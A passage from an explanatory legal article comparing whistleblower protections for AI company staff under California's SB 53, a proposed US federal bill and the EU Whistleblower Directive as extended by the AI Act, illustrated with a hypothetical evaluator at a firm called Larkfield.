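President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding grants from states that have them, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order cannot block states. The administration can sue, but SB 53 remains in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

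### The EU directive and the AI Act

The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) in 2019. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends the directive to reports of infringements of that Act from 2 August 2026. Before then, someone who reported an AI company was protected only if the report concerned a subject the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

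The directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees, former staff, job applicants, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. The last group includes testers employed by outside firms, whom the American bill leaves unprotected. The directive also protects colleagues who help a whistleblower.

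Her report must concern a breach of EU law, which includes a breach that is very likely to happen and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. The AI Act makes many safety practices legal duties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. If Larkfield released its model in Europe with a score of 14 and no extra safeguards, an evaluator would have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, even though Larkfield had set the limit of 10 itself. A lawful military contract would not qualify, because the AI Act excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes.

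Some countries protect more than the directive requires. Irish law, like British law, covers reports of danger to any individual's health or safety, whether or not a company has broken a rule. Because the United Kingdom has left the EU, staff there, including those at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, have to rely on British law.

The directive's main weakness is that it depends on national legislation. A country whose whistleblower law lists the EU acts it covers may need to add the AI Act to the list, and a worker normally can't enforce a directive directly against a private employer. She could argue that Article 87 applies without national legislation because it is part of a regulation, but relying on that argument would be risky because it is untested.

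### Contracts, trade secrets and going public

Under Article 24, no agreement, policy or condition of employment, including an arbitration agreement, can waive or limit the directive's rights. Under Article 21, a person who meets the directive's conditions does not violate any restriction on disclosure if she reasonably believes that the information is necessary to reveal the breach she is reporting. This rule expressly covers claims for breach of contract, unlike the American trade-secret immunity, so a company could not sue her under its confidentiality agreement for the report.

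The same principle applies to trade secrets. If a whistleblower meets the conditions, the disclosure counts as lawful under EU trade-secret law, and authorities may use or pass on the secret only as far as they need to follow up the report. The necessity requirement protects the company's know-how. Larkfield's evaluator could easily meet it for the score, the limit and the refusal of further testing. To include the training mix, she would need reasonable grounds to think that nobody could understand the breach without it.

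Article 21 also protects a whistleblower from liability for acquiring or accessing the evidence, unless she committed a separate crime, such as hacking, to get it. A researcher who kept a copy of a test report she was entitled to read would be in a much better position than her American colleague, who would breach her confidentiality agreement by keeping it.

Unlike SB 53 and the federal bill, the directive protects some disclosures to the public. Article 15 allows them in these situations:

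- She has reported to an authority, whether or not she told the company first, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. An authority has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.
- She reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible.
- She reasonably believes that an authority would be likely to expose her to retaliation or to leave the breach unaddressed, perhaps because someone could destroy the evidence.

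An evaluator who reports only to the company and waits does not meet the first condition. One who went to an authority on 1 September 2026 could normally go public in early December if the authority had done nothing. This rule is close to what the Right to Warn signatories asked for in 2024, but it replaces their vaguer condition, that other processes had "failed", with a deadline. If the authority answered promptly and the evaluator disagreed with the answer, a court would have to judge whether the authority's action was appropriate.

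If the company then punishes the whistleblower, the directive presumes that it did so because of her report, and the company has to prove that it had other, justified grounds. The directive does not free her to criticise the company in general, because it does not override a non-disparagement clause that covers opinions about lawful conduct.

### The AI Office's channel

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel for whistleblowers on 24 November 2025. People can report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously, in any official EU language, and use an encrypted inbox to answer questions and receive updates. Because the office can ask for more detail later, a whistleblower can begin with a summary and leave out know-how. Article 6 of the directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as those who report to national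 authorities.

The AI Office's reporting channel opened about eight months before Article 87 took effect, so early users had to rely on other protection. A researcher in San Francisco still does. She can report to the AI Office, but the American trade-secret immunity covers only disclosures to federal, state and local officials, and section 1102.5 protects reports about breaches of American law. American law could therefore leave her unprotected even when the office is the regulator best able to act on her information.

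The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI may help whistleblowers a little. Under the code, one sign of a healthy attitude to risk is that a company does not retaliate against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks. This is weaker than a right to sue, but the AI Office can ask a company that signed the code how it meets the commitment.

The table compares SB 53, without California's general whistleblower law, with the federal bill as introduced and the EU directive as it applies to the AI Act.

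| | SB 53 (in force) | Federal bill (not passed) | EU rules (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Almost anyone who learned of the breach through work, including former staff and contractors' employees |
| Subject | Breaches of the Act's transparency rules; specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk | Security lapses that could allow theft of advanced AI; breaches of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act |
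| Recipients | State Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, colleagues with power to act | The company, national authorities, the AI Office |
| Public disclosure | Not protected | Not protected | Protected if an authority has failed to act in time, the danger is imminent or manifest, or reporting to an authority would be unsafe or futile |
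| Effect on contracts | Bans terms that prevent protected reports | Voids waivers of its rights and forced arbitration, but does not ban restrictive terms | Voids waivers and forced arbitration; lifts confidentiality duties where disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach |
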